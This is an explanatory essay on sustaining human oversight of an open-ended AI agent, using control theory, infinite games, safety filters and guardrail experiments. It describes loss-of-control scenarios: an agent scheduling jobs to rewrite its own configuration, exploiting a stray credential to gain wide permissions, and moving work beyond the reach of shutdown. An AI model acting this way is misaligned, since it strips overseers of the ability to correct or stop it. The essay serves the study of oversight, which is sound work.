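# Can human oversight of a long-running AI agent be sustained over an open-ended deployment?

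## What it means to sustain oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, usually with tools such as a terminal, a web browser or an email account. Many tasks end once the agent has done something specific, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. An open-ended deployment has no fixed end date or step limit, and the agent, its tools and its surroundings may all change during it. For example, a company might put an agent in charge of maintaining its software, which involves reading bug reports, writing and testing fixes, installing security updates and releasing new versions to customers, with no date set for this to stop.

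At the company, a team of engineers reads a daily summary of the agent's changes, a monitoring program raises an alarm when the agent touches the payment system, and the head of engineering is authorised to shut the agent off. Together they are the overseer, which means the person, team or organisation, along with any monitoring tools it uses, whose job is to watch and restrict the agent. Whether this arrangement works depends on the overseer's power to intervene, meaning its actual ability to restrict, correct or stop the agent. The company may have that power on the first day, but the question is whether it can keep it for five or fifteen years.

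### Watching, acting and being allowed to act

An overseer can see what an agent is doing and still be unable to stop it. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user who could not remotely halt an agent that had begun deleting an email inbox. The opposite failure is also possible. An engineer might be able to cut off the maintenance agent's access in seconds but see no reason in the daily summary to do so.

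Formal authority to stop an agent is different from the practical ability to stop it. The company's policy may authorize the head of engineering to stop the agent, but doing so at three in the morning requires someone who is awake and has working credentials. The shutdown must also reach the jobs that the agent has scheduled on other machines, and the company must be able to manage without the agent for a while. Any of these conditions can fail while the policy stays the same. The agent's disposition matters too. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseer. Corrigibility makes the power to intervene easier to keep, but the overseer still needs practical means such as working credentials.

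Laws and standards often blur these distinctions. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that the EU AI Act and other regulatory texts rely on "human oversight" although its meaning is unsettled, and they propose separating oversight from control. They define control, following research on company boards, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Control operates before or while the agent acts, through technical or operational means. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or operates at the level of policy and governance. In the software company, control could be a release system that blocks any change to the payment code until an engineer signs it, while oversight could be a monthly audit of what the agent released.

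Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection, such as the alarm on the payment system, as oversight, but it prevents harm only if the person who gets the alert has some control over the system. They conclude that preventive oversight needs control. So when people ask whether oversight of an agent can last, meaning whether anyone will still be able to stop it, they are asking mostly about control in Manheim and Homewood's sense.

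Control requires either that somebody define in advance what the agent may do or that a person judge in real time. Limits set in advance presuppose a known system and enough feedback from it, and Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls that limit failures becomes impossible if the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained. For an open-ended deployment, whose context can change, their argument seems to show that the company cannot write its rules in the first year and leave them, though taken literally it would rule out sustained oversight of any such deployment. The company needs people who notice when the rules no longer fit and can rewrite them.

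Real-time judgement can also exist in name only. Manheim and Homewood warn that designers can include a "human in the loop" just to tick a box in what is really an automated process. An engineer who approves two hundred of the agent's changes a day has formal authority over every one of them, but she may understand only some of them well enough to have a reason to refuse.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start further back. Much of the writing on loss of control, they complain, never establishes what control is, and treats its loss as a failure to constrain an AI system. They define it by goals instead. Someone is in control who can set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. For the software company this takes several things at once:

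- It must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- It needs "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the capacity to act often enough.
- The goals of the parts, such as the agent and the engineering team, must fit well enough with those of the company and with one another.

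On this account, control comes in levels. If the team fails to stop a bad release on Tuesday night but restores the old version on Wednesday, it has lost control of the release but kept control of the product. Control also depends on whose control is meant, since the vendor that supplies the underlying model may be able to cut the agent off when the company cannot. And people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

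This is a wider idea than the power to intervene. An agent could ignore every stop command and still keep the software in perfect order. The company would be getting what it wants for now, but if it changed its mind, the change would not take effect, so it fails Chin and colleagues' requirement about resetting goals. A company could also have a flawless off switch but no other way to keep its software running. A test of the switch alone would miss this dependence, but the wider definition covers it. The "actual ability" in the power to intervene therefore has to include being able to bear the consequences of using it.

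### Three readings of "sustained"

Even with the power to intervene pinned down, there are three different things that "sustaining" it could mean.

The strictest reading is *permanence*, which means that the overseer never loses the power to oversee the agent, in any course the deployment could take. A single lapse refutes this claim, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Only an argument about every possible course could establish it, because even a long record without lapses leaves out events that have not happened yet.

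A less strict reading is *recovery*, in which the power may lapse but the overseer can regain it from any state the deployment reaches. This is closer to how people treat most machinery. Without a time limit on recovery, though, no lapse can ever count as a failure, because the power might still return later. Regaining the power also does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, and an hour is enough time to delete a customer database. A useful version of this reading therefore needs a deadline for recovery and some limit on the damage the agent can do before it.

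The last reading is *bounded risk*, which allows the overseer to lose the power for good, but only with a small, stated probability. That probability means little unless the period it covers is also stated. A one per cent chance of loss over the whole deployment is very different from one per cent a year, because a yearly risk recurs every year the deployment runs.

Whether oversight can be sustained depends on which of these meanings is intended. Suppose the company's stop command fails for two hours in the third year because a security certificate has expired. This lapse violates permanence but satisfies recovery, provided two hours was within the deadline. Under bounded risk, a single short lapse barely changes the estimate, though it should prompt the company to check what else has gone untested.

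### What changes while the agent runs

Time alone does not weaken an off switch. What threatens the power to intervene is whatever happens to change in that time.

The agent itself may change. The vendor may replace the model, the agent's memory may fill with notes from earlier work, or the agent may rewrite its own instructions. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, which people noticed two weeks later. From such cases they conclude that a safety check that was right when somebody made it can go out of date. Suppose an output passes if its estimated risk *R* = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*] is below some threshold, where *h* is the harm from a future output *A* and *M* is the observer's picture of the system so far. A later output can still exceed the threshold. Sheth and colleagues use "open-ended" in another sense, for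 AI systems that keep producing novel things, and the maintenance agent need not be one of those. But they see a continuum, with agents that have persistent memory somewhere along it.

The agent's permissions also change. Engineers who tire of approving routine updates may let the agent release them without approval, then let it handle the database too, and each step looks small. The agent's environment changes at the same time. The company may buy another firm, adopt a payment system that the old alarm does not cover, or connect the agent to agents run by its suppliers.

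Oversight can also weaken because overseers come to understand the system less well, even if the agent stays the same. The people who wrote the software leave, and their successors know it mainly from the agent's summaries. Manheim and Homewood stress that meaningful oversight requires understanding a system's inputs, outputs and components, and how it responds to change.

Finally, an organization loses more by stopping the agent as it comes to rely on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much. The company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These figures are probably at the high end, since they come from a survey at a firm that makes such agents. Still, a manager who would give up two-fifths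 of a team to keep the agents has a strong reason not to turn them off. The changes also reinforce one another. As the agent does more of the work, the engineers get less practice, and it becomes harder to do without the agent.

### How long agents work unaided

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do without help is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the agent attempt the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

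In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that by April 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The wide interval is less surprising given that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January took a person eight hours or longer. In May, METR added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

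METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), uses much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the figure from the news site The Information. A work week is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its old suite, but most of the new suite's human completion times are estimates, so the week is best taken as an order of magnitude.

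The trend is more certain than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doublings are also not all equal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

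These are also mostly tidy tasks, with answers that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Real work also looks harder. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March, but they suggest that agents succeed half the time only on tasks of a few hours at most, well short of a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in practice. By Faisal's summary, he gets horizons at 80% reliability of about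 nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. A software company's work includes both tidy tasks, such as fixing a bug with a failing test, and less tidy ones, such as deciding which parts of an ageing system to replace.

METR says the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously, so none of these numbers is a length of deployment. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems in a row are not a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people. A maintenance agent that closes twenty half-hour tickets a day will do more than 10,000 hours of human work in three years, though none of its tasks would take a person longer than half an hour.

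Running time is another separate quantity. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ended after about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The maintenance agent has no set end point. For its overseer, the time horizon matters mainly as a guide to how much work can arrive at once. If the agent can finish a week's worth of engineering in a fraction of a week, the team has a week's worth of changes to understand before it can tell whether to intervene, and by then the agent may have delivered the next batch.

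## Games without an end: when an overseer can hold on forever

In the strictest sense, sustained oversight means permanent oversight, and showing that it is possible requires an argument that covers every course a deployment could take. Mathematicians can reason about all of these courses at once by treating the deployment as an endless game between the agent and the overseer. They work out whether one player has a strategy that succeeds against anything the other might do. If the overseer has such a strategy, it can keep the power to intervene forever. The results are exact, but they hold only where the real situation fits the mathematical definition of a game.

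### Strategies and winning

*Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games* (Martin, 2020) sets out the basic version. Two players take turns choosing natural numbers and never stop, so a complete play is an infinite sequence. The player who moves first wins if the play belongs to a given set *A* of such sequences, and otherwise the opponent wins. The numbers are only labels for moves. For the software company with the maintenance agent, 0 could mean that the agent asks for a permission and 1 that it releases an update, and the engineers' replies would have their own numbers. *Unbeatable Strategies* (Khomskii, 2013) points out that *A* can also include the rules of the game, if anyone who plays an illegal move loses at once.

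A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every possible history of play. It is a winning strategy if the player who follows it wins no matter what the opponent does, so the player doesn't have to guess the opponent's intentions or skill. The players cannot both have one, because if they played their winning strategies against each other, both would have to win. But neither might have one. Mathematicians call a game determined if one player has a winning strategy.

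Games that stop after a fixed number of moves are always determined, meaning that one of the players has a winning strategy. If the first player has one, she has a move such that, for every reply, she has another move, and so on to the last move, and she wins. If she has no such strategy, then for every move she makes, the opponent has a reply such that, for every further move, he has another reply, and so on to the last move, and she does not win. This is a winning strategy for the opponent. The argument swaps "there is a move" with "for every move" one step at a time until it reaches the last move, so it does not work for a game that never ends.

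### Either the overseer can hold on or the agent can force a loss

In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart solved the problem for games in which one player, if they win, does so after a finite number of moves. A set of plays is open if every play in it has a finite beginning that guarantees the play is in the set, however the players continue. A set is closed if the plays outside it form an open set. The Gale–Stewart theorem is that a game is determined whenever *A* is open or closed.

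If the overseer ever loses the power to intervene, it does so at some finite moment, and nothing that happens later can change the fact that it lost that power. The plays with a loss therefore form an open set, and the plays without one form a closed set. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad must never happen a safety specification.

To prove this, suppose that the agent is trying to bring about a loss and has no winning strategy from the current position. Then whatever the agent does next, the overseer has a reply after which the agent still has no winning strategy. Otherwise, the agent would have some move *x* after which every reply left it with a winning strategy. Playing *x* and then following the strategy for whichever reply came would be a winning strategy from the current position, which contradicts the assumption. So the overseer can keep choosing suitable replies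 forever. Play never reaches a loss this way, because at a loss the agent has already won and so trivially has a winning strategy.

Khomskii describes the overseer's strategy as "make no mistakes". Openness matters only in the last step of the argument. It means that any loss must happen at a finite stage, so an overseer that survives every finite stage has won. If the result depended on the whole infinite play, the overseer could survive every stage and still lose.

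If an overseer and an agent fit the definition, either the overseer has a strategy that avoids loss forever or the agent has a strategy that forces a loss at some finite stage, but not both. The agent may never use such a strategy. If it is corrigible, for example, it might stay in a winning position for years. Oversight would then last because of the agent's disposition, and a change in that disposition could end it.

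The theorem also does not establish which of the two is true. Similarly, mathematicians know that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, but they don't know which. To follow the make-no-mistakes strategy, an overseer would have to know, at every position, whether the agent already has a winning strategy.

### Beyond open and closed games

Some goals an overseer might have, such as regaining the power after every lapse, are neither open nor closed. Donald Martin's Borel determinacy theorem covers these too. In 1975 he proved that every game with a Borel set *A* is determined. The Borel sets are the sets one can build from open sets by taking complements and countable unions, as many times as one likes. Philip Wolfe had proved determinacy for the next level above open and closed sets in 1955, and Morton Davis for the level after that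 in 1964.

He "unravels" a complicated game into a simpler one in which each move carries more information, and repeats this until the set is open or closed, where Gale and Stewart's theorem applies. The moves become enormous as a result, growing into sets of numbers, then sets of sets of numbers, and so on. The proof is intricate, but there is little reason to doubt it, since *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (2025) gives a version that a computer can check.

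Undetermined games exist if one accepts the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory. The construction goes through all possible strategies and, for each, sets aside a play that defeats it. Khomskii credits the result to Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus, while *A Brief History of Determinacy* credits an earlier one to Gale and Stewart. The construction doesn't define the set *A*, so nobody could write *A* into a company's policy. People's goals for oversight are low in the Borel hierarchy, where one of the two players always has a winning strategy.

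### How long the agent might need

If the agent can force a loss, the company will want to know by when. In 1912, Ernst Zermelo asked a similar question about chess, whether a player who can force a win can always do so within some fixed number of moves.

The winning side can force its win within some fixed number of moves if the losing side has only finitely many legal moves at each turn. When the agent follows a winning strategy, the overseer's possible plays form a tree, with a branch for each choice, and each path ends when the overseer loses. If no number of moves were enough, the tree would have infinitely many points. Dénes Kőnig proved that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point has an infinite path. But an infinite path would be a play in which the agent follows its winning strategy and never wins, which is impossible.

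Without the condition, there may be no bound. For example, the overseer might be able to start by freezing the agent for any number of days it chooses, and the agent might seize control the day after the freeze ends. The agent would then always win, but no date set in advance would be late enough for every case. A real overseer has a finite set of responses, so the bound would exist for the company. But it counts moves, and might be far too large to be useful.

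### Computing where the overseer is safe

When the game has finitely many states, and the moves available depend only on the current state, a simple algorithm finds the overseer's winning region, which is the set of states from which it has a winning strategy. The algorithm works backwards from loss:

1. Start with a set *Z* that contains only the loss states.
2. Mark every state outside *Z* where the agent moves and at least one of its moves leads into *Z*.
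3. Mark every state outside *Z* where the overseer moves and all of its moves lead into *Z*.
4. Add all the marked states to *Z* at the same time, which completes one round.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round adds nothing. The states left outside *Z* are the winning region.

At any state outside *Z*, the agent has no move into *Z* and the overseer has at least one move that avoids it. The overseer can therefore keep play outside *Z* forever by choosing each move based only on the current state. From a state added to *Z* in round *k*, the agent can force a loss within *k* moves, counting both players' moves. Every round but the last adds at least one state, so the agent needs at most as many moves as there are states other than loss.

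A simplified model of the company's arrangement could have six states. The agent moves during normal work (N), when it has wide permissions (W), and in quarantine (Q), where it can only submit to a review. The overseer moves when the agent has requested a permission (P) and at a review (R). In the last state (L), the company has lost the power to intervene. From normal work, the agent either requests a permission or comes up for review. The overseer can refuse a request, which returns the agent to normal work, or grant the agent wide permissions. After a review, the overseer can send the agent back to work or into quarantine. An agent with wide permissions can make another request or take control, which leads to L.

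| State | Who moves | Moves to | Original game | With the extra move N to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, normal work | agent | P or R | safe | enters *Z* in round 2 |
| W, wide permissions | agent | P or L | enters *Z* in round 1 | enters *Z* in round 1 |
| Q, quarantine | agent | R | safe | safe |
| P, permission request | overseer | N or W | safe | enters *Z* in round 3 |
| R, review | overseer | N or Q | safe | safe |
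| L, loss | nobody | – | in *Z* from the start | in *Z* from the start |

In the original game, W is added to *Z* in the first round because the agent can move from there to L. No other position is added, because the agent can reach W only if the overseer chooses it at P, and the overseer can choose N instead. So the overseer is safe in N, P, R and Q. Its strategy is never to grant wide permissions, and it can make any choice at reviews.

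Suppose the agent gains one more move, from N straight to W, perhaps because it has found a credential left in a log file. W goes into *Z* as before. N follows in round 2, because the agent can now move from there to W. P goes in during round 3, because refusing the request leads to N and granting it leads to W, both of which are already in *Z*. R stays out because the overseer can still choose quarantine, and Q stays out because it leads only to R. The overseer's winning region has shrunk from four states to two, even though the overseer has kept all its moves.

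If the agent is at normal work when it finds the credential, the overseer's position is already lost in the game's sense, although nothing has gone wrong yet and a daily summary would look the same as the day before. If the agent is under review when it finds the credential, the overseer can hold on only by sending it to quarantine every time, forever. That satisfies permanence, but the company gets no more work out of the agent. An overseer that needs that work does not really have this strategy, even though the graph includes the moves.

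### Never losing control and regaining it again and again

On the same graph, the states from which the overseer can win depend on its goal. Suppose L is no longer the end, because the vendor can always cut the agent off from outside and bring it to a review. This adds a move from L to R, made by the overseer's side. In the version with the credential, the agent can still force a lapse from N, W or P, so the overseer still loses from those states under permanence. But if the overseer's goal is to regain control after every lapse, it now wins from every state, because each visit to L leads straight back to R. If the agent moved at L instead and could choose to stay there, the overseer would again win only from R and Q.

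No finite stretch of play can settle whether an overseer will keep regaining control forever, because the next lapse might be permanent. Khomskii describes a game with this kind of winning condition, in which one player wins if the number 5 comes up infinitely often. The set of winning plays is neither open nor closed, but it is the intersection of infinitely many open sets: the plays with at least one 5, those with at least two, and so on. Wolfe's theorem covers sets of this form, so these games are determined too.

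A deadline makes the problem easy again. If the company insists on regaining the power within two hours, it can record in each state how long the stop command has been out of action, and count anything over two hours as a loss. Every violation then happens at a definite moment, so this is a safety game, and the backward algorithm solves it. The graph gets bigger, with up to about 120 times as many states if the clock ticks once a minute. The company could handle a damage limit the same way, by adding a running total of the damage to each state. The useful version of recovery, with a deadline and a damage limit, is therefore permanence on a larger graph with a looser definition of loss.

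### Turning the winning region into a run-time check

Control engineers have long faced the same problem with machines, whose states are quantities such as speed and position. They use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set of states from which a system can stay within its limits forever. A car moving at speed *v*, with brakes that can slow it by at most *a*, can stop before hitting stationary traffic only if the traffic is at least *v*²/(2*a*) away. At 30 metres per second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres. A car 60 metres away has not hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer avoid a crash. A useful warning therefore has to come just before the car leaves the kernel.

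In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used this idea to check a learning system's actions. They computed the winning region in advance and put a program called a shield between the learner and its surroundings. One type of shield gives the learner a list of the actions that keep play in the winning region, whatever the surroundings do next. The other type lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it would take play out of the region. The shield can be built without knowing how the learner works, and it forbids an action only if a violation might otherwise become unavoidable.

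Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. They model this as a safety game with 602 states and derive from it a shield that blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The shield has to act this early because opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres.

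The shield depends on a model of the surroundings, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The abstraction may be coarse, but it has to allow for everything the real surroundings can do. If the tank does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the system, because the shield has to work only in surroundings that match the abstraction. A proof that assumes the tank doesn't leak would therefore still be valid if it did, but it would no longer cover that tank.

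In the six-state example, a shield on the agent's actions would in effect change who moves. If a gateway can block the agent from using the stray credential, the agent no longer controls the move from N to W, and all four states are safe again. If the gateway can also block the move from W to L, W is safe too. The shield works only for actions that pass through the gateway.

### The human–AI safety filter

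*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends the method from physical machines to conversations and other interactions between people and AI systems. It defines safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. In one example, a child asks a chatbot how to prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so a safe answer would specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

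They model this as a game on the AI system's internal state *z*, its current representation of the whole interaction. A margin function ℓ(*z*) measures how far the situation is from failure, and is negative inside the failure set. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the AI system does its best to stay safe and the person behaves as badly as the model allows:

*V*(*z*) = max (over AI policies) min (over human behaviours) min (over all times *t*) ℓ(*z*ₜ)

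The maximal safe set consists of the states where *V*(*z*) is at least zero, and it corresponds to the winning region. One can compute *V* backwards, because the value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state under best play. On the six-state graph, with the overseer in the protecting role and a margin of −1 at L and 1 everywhere else, this gives the same answer as the algorithm above. Bajcsy and Fisac's version of the equation also averages over what the AI system may observe next. A guarantee that covers every possible course of play would have to use the worst observation instead, because the average can be good even when one observation leads to failure.

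Their safety filter has three parts. A fallback policy aims only to avoid failure. A monitor predicts, for each action the AI system proposes, whether the fallback could still keep things safe afterwards. An intervention rule allows the action if so and otherwise substitutes a safe one, such as the fallback's own choice. By the paper's Theorem 1, if the monitor predicts that the fallback would keep things safe from the initial state, the filtered system never enters the failure set, for any task the AI system is pursuing and any human behaviour within the model's limits.

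The argument is by induction. Suppose the fallback would work from the current state. If the filter lets an action through, the monitor has confirmed that the fallback will still work afterwards. If the filter uses the fallback instead, the system follows a course that was already going to stay safe. In both cases, the fallback would still work from the next state, and so on forever. The argument holds even with a poor fallback, though the filter then steps in more often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. It does require the monitor to be right about what the fallback can do.

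Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet. Developers would have to learn the monitor and the fallback from data, which will probably limit them to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. The failure set is also the AI system's own estimate of when things may have gone wrong, so the guarantee does not cover harms the system cannot recognise.

### When the overseer is the protector

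In Bajcsy and Fisac's game, the AI system protects people from harm, and the worst case is something a person does. Oversight reverses these roles, so the overseer is the protector and the worst case is something the agent does. The failure set is the set of states in which the stop command no longer works. The mathematics is the same but is harder to apply.

The filter must now run on the overseer's picture of the situation rather than the agent's internal state, because an agent that supplies its own risk assessment is in effect guarding itself. The overseer's picture comes from logs, alerts and summaries, some of which the agent writes. The fallback must be something the overseer can do without the agent's help, such as revoking its credentials or cutting its network access. Bajcsy and Fisac make their optimism conditional on a filter that unauthorised parties cannot remove or alter, and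 those parties include an agent with unrestricted access to the company's servers.

The worst case is also harder to limit for an agent than for an aircraft. Engineers who analyse aircraft collisions assume a maximum thrust and angle of attack for each plane, since a game against a plane that could do anything would be hopeless. These assumptions are called an operational design domain. For an agent, they might be that it cannot guess a password or talk an engineer into disabling an alarm. A plane's engines and airframe keep its limits much the same for years, but an agent's limits depend on its skills, and the vendor may replace the model with a more skilled one next month.

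The margin is also hard to measure. A car can measure its distance from an obstacle in metres, but distance from a broken stop command has no obvious unit. The company could count the independent ways it has to stop the agent, or compare the time a shutdown takes with the time the agent would need to prevent it, but both measures are crude. The company might not even know when it has entered the failure set, because a broken stop command looks just like a working one until somebody tries it.

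The reversal does give reviewers a better question. For each action, they would ask whether the company could still stop the agent afterwards, rather than whether the action does any harm. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes moving a nightly job to a supplier's server, where it will cost less to run. A check for harmful content would allow this, but a safety filter would block it if the company's shutdown does not reach that server.

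### Guardrail experiments

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues ran the most direct test of these ideas on language models. They trained ReGuard, a small language model with about a billion parameters, to act as both monitor and fallback for other models. It was trained by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes, such as collisions, to estimate how close to failure things will get after each possible action. They tested it in three simulated settings: steering a car past obstacles, keeping a shopping cart within a budget and advising a driver.

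In the driving test, the models received a text description of the road and chose among three steering commands. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of drives and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail with direct access to the simulator's true state, a practical upper limit, succeeded in 85.2%. The best general-purpose model tested without special training, GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, succeeded in 39.5%, though that result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

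The monitor was the weak point, flagging only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's fallback could not have kept the car safe. It overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, and Theorem 1 depends on the monitor judging that correctly.

Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail, ReGuard, to monitor three language models of increasing size, with the guardrail intervening only when it predicted trouble. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels outputs safe or unsafe, which they retrained to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which isn't an option for a real car in motion. Models guarded by LlamaGuard reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones.

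Giving LlamaGuard a recovery policy hardly helped. Even a policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of drives when it did all the steering was of little use as a fallback, because by the time the classifier detected a crash in the next step, it was often too late to avoid it. This is good evidence for the central idea of the winning region, that an alarm has to sound when recovery is about to become impossible, which can be well before anything looks wrong.

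The other results are weaker. In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to get the total under $50. There were only eight starting carts, and ReGuard succeeded on seven (87.5%), against five (62.5%) for the model it was trained from. GPT-4o did as well as ReGuard without training for the task.

In the advice test, the guardrail could act only by persuading a simulated driver, itself a language model. This is closer to the position of a monitoring program that can warn an engineer but cannot block anything. Success rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with one driver persona and from 26.4% to 41.6% with the other, so more than half of the second driver's trips still failed. To achieve this, ReGuard had to step in at 62% and 72% of the time steps, and Pandya and colleagues helped it by putting the correct steering command in its prompt.

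None of this tests an overseer against an opponent. Pandya and colleagues drop the worst-case human from the value function, and the models behind the guardrail drove badly but did not try to get around it. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably shows when things have gone wrong. Developers can build one for a car among obstacles, but for the slow loss of a stop command in a working company, they would first have to work out what to simulate. A failure rate of 18.8% per short drive is also far above the zero that permanent oversight requires, though it is much better than the alternatives.

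### What the guarantees assume

The overseer needs a complete list of states. Real systems have a great many, since 40 yes-or-no facts about permissions, servers and credentials give about a trillion combinations. Engineers shorten the list by merging states that differ only in ways that do not matter, as Alshiekh and colleagues do with the water tank. But someone has to decide which differences matter, and if the list leaves out whether the shutdown reaches the supplier's server, the algorithm may classify as safe a state from which the agent can force a loss. If the agent's memory can grow without limit, the list may be infinite, and then no general algorithm can settle every case.

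The list of moves must also be complete. The credential in the log file shows what can happen when one is missing. The theorems assume that both players see everything that has happened so far. Khomskii sets aside games in which one player has information the other lacks, as well as games with chance or simultaneous moves. In a real deployment, the agent may know about the credential long before the engineers do.

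Finally, the players take turns, so the agent always waits for the overseer's reply, whereas real agents wait only if someone makes them. The six-state game can represent an overseer who is asleep or busy if we specify what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the company's system approves any permission request left unanswered for an hour. In the worst case the overseer misses the request, so P behaves like a state where the agent moves. Even in the original game, without the stray credential, W is added to *Z* first, then P, then N, and only R and Q remain safe. If the system instead refuses unanswered requests, a missed reply at P returns the agent to normal work, and all four states stay safe.

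Reviews can also go unanswered. If unanswered requests count as approved and an unanswered review sends the agent back to work, then R is added to *Z* after N, and Q is added after R, which leaves the overseer with no safe state. The company could avoid this without hiring night staff by keeping the agent in quarantine until a person releases it.

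## When the agent gains new moves or cannot be fully observed

A deployed agent can break two of the assumptions behind the overseer's guarantees. It may gain tools, accounts and connected systems faster than anyone can add them to the list of moves, and it may act where nobody looks until later. Mathematicians have studied games that drop these assumptions one at a time. Many are puzzles about chessboards and fires, and their solvers make no claims about AI, but the puzzles provide an exact comparison between how fast one player's options grow and how fast the other player can close them.

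### The angel problem

John Conway's angel problem is a game played on an infinite chessboard. Each turn, the devil permanently removes one square. The angel then jumps to any remaining square at most *k* king's moves away, and she can fly over removed squares. The number *k*, called her power, never changes. The devil wins if she ever has nowhere to land, and the angel wins if she can keep moving forever. In the comparison with oversight, the angel is the agent and the devil is the overseer.

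On an intact board, an angel of power *k* could be on any of (2*kt* + 1)² squares after *t* turns, while the devil removes only *t* squares in that time. After 100 turns, an angel of power 1 could be on any of 40,401 squares, and the devil would have removed 100. Conway (1996) reports in *The Angel Problem* that Elwyn Berlekamp showed the devil can still beat an angel of power 1 on any board of at least 32 by 33 squares.

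If the devil wins, it does so after finitely many moves, so by Gale and Stewart's theorem one of the two players has a winning strategy for each power. For powers above 1, nobody knew which player had it. Conway offered $100 for a proof that an angel of some power can win and $1,000 for a proof that the devil can trap every angel. In 2007, four independent papers proved that an angel of high enough power can win. Two of them, Máthé's *The Angel of power 2 wins* (2007) and Kloster's *A solution to the Angel Problem* (2007), showed that power 2 is enough.

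The threshold is sharp for an angel that has to walk like a chess king, one square at a time and never across a gap. Martin Kutz and Attila Pór showed that the devil can trap her if she averages fewer than two steps per removal, and Máthé later showed that she escapes at exactly two.

### How the devil traps a slow angel

The devil beats the angel of power 1 by removing squares far ahead of her, where she will have to pass later. Bernstein, Crone and colleagues (2021), in *Sneaky Angel and Devil Game*, start with an angel that moves up one row every turn. The devil picks a row *n* squares above her. While she climbs the first half of the way, he removes every second square in a stretch of that row, keeping it centred above her. At the halfway point she can still reach a part of the row about *n* squares wide, but he has already removed half of its squares. He then fills in the gaps, starting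 with those nearest her. The part she can reach narrows as she climbs, and a little after three-quarters of the way up, he has removed all of it.

The devil needs more preparation to trap an angel that can move in any direction. He first builds the four corners of a huge box, far enough away that she cannot reach them before he finishes. This leaves one opening in each side. Whenever she heads for an opening, he walls it off as he would if she could move only in that direction. While she stays in the middle, he removes the squares inside the box until none are left.

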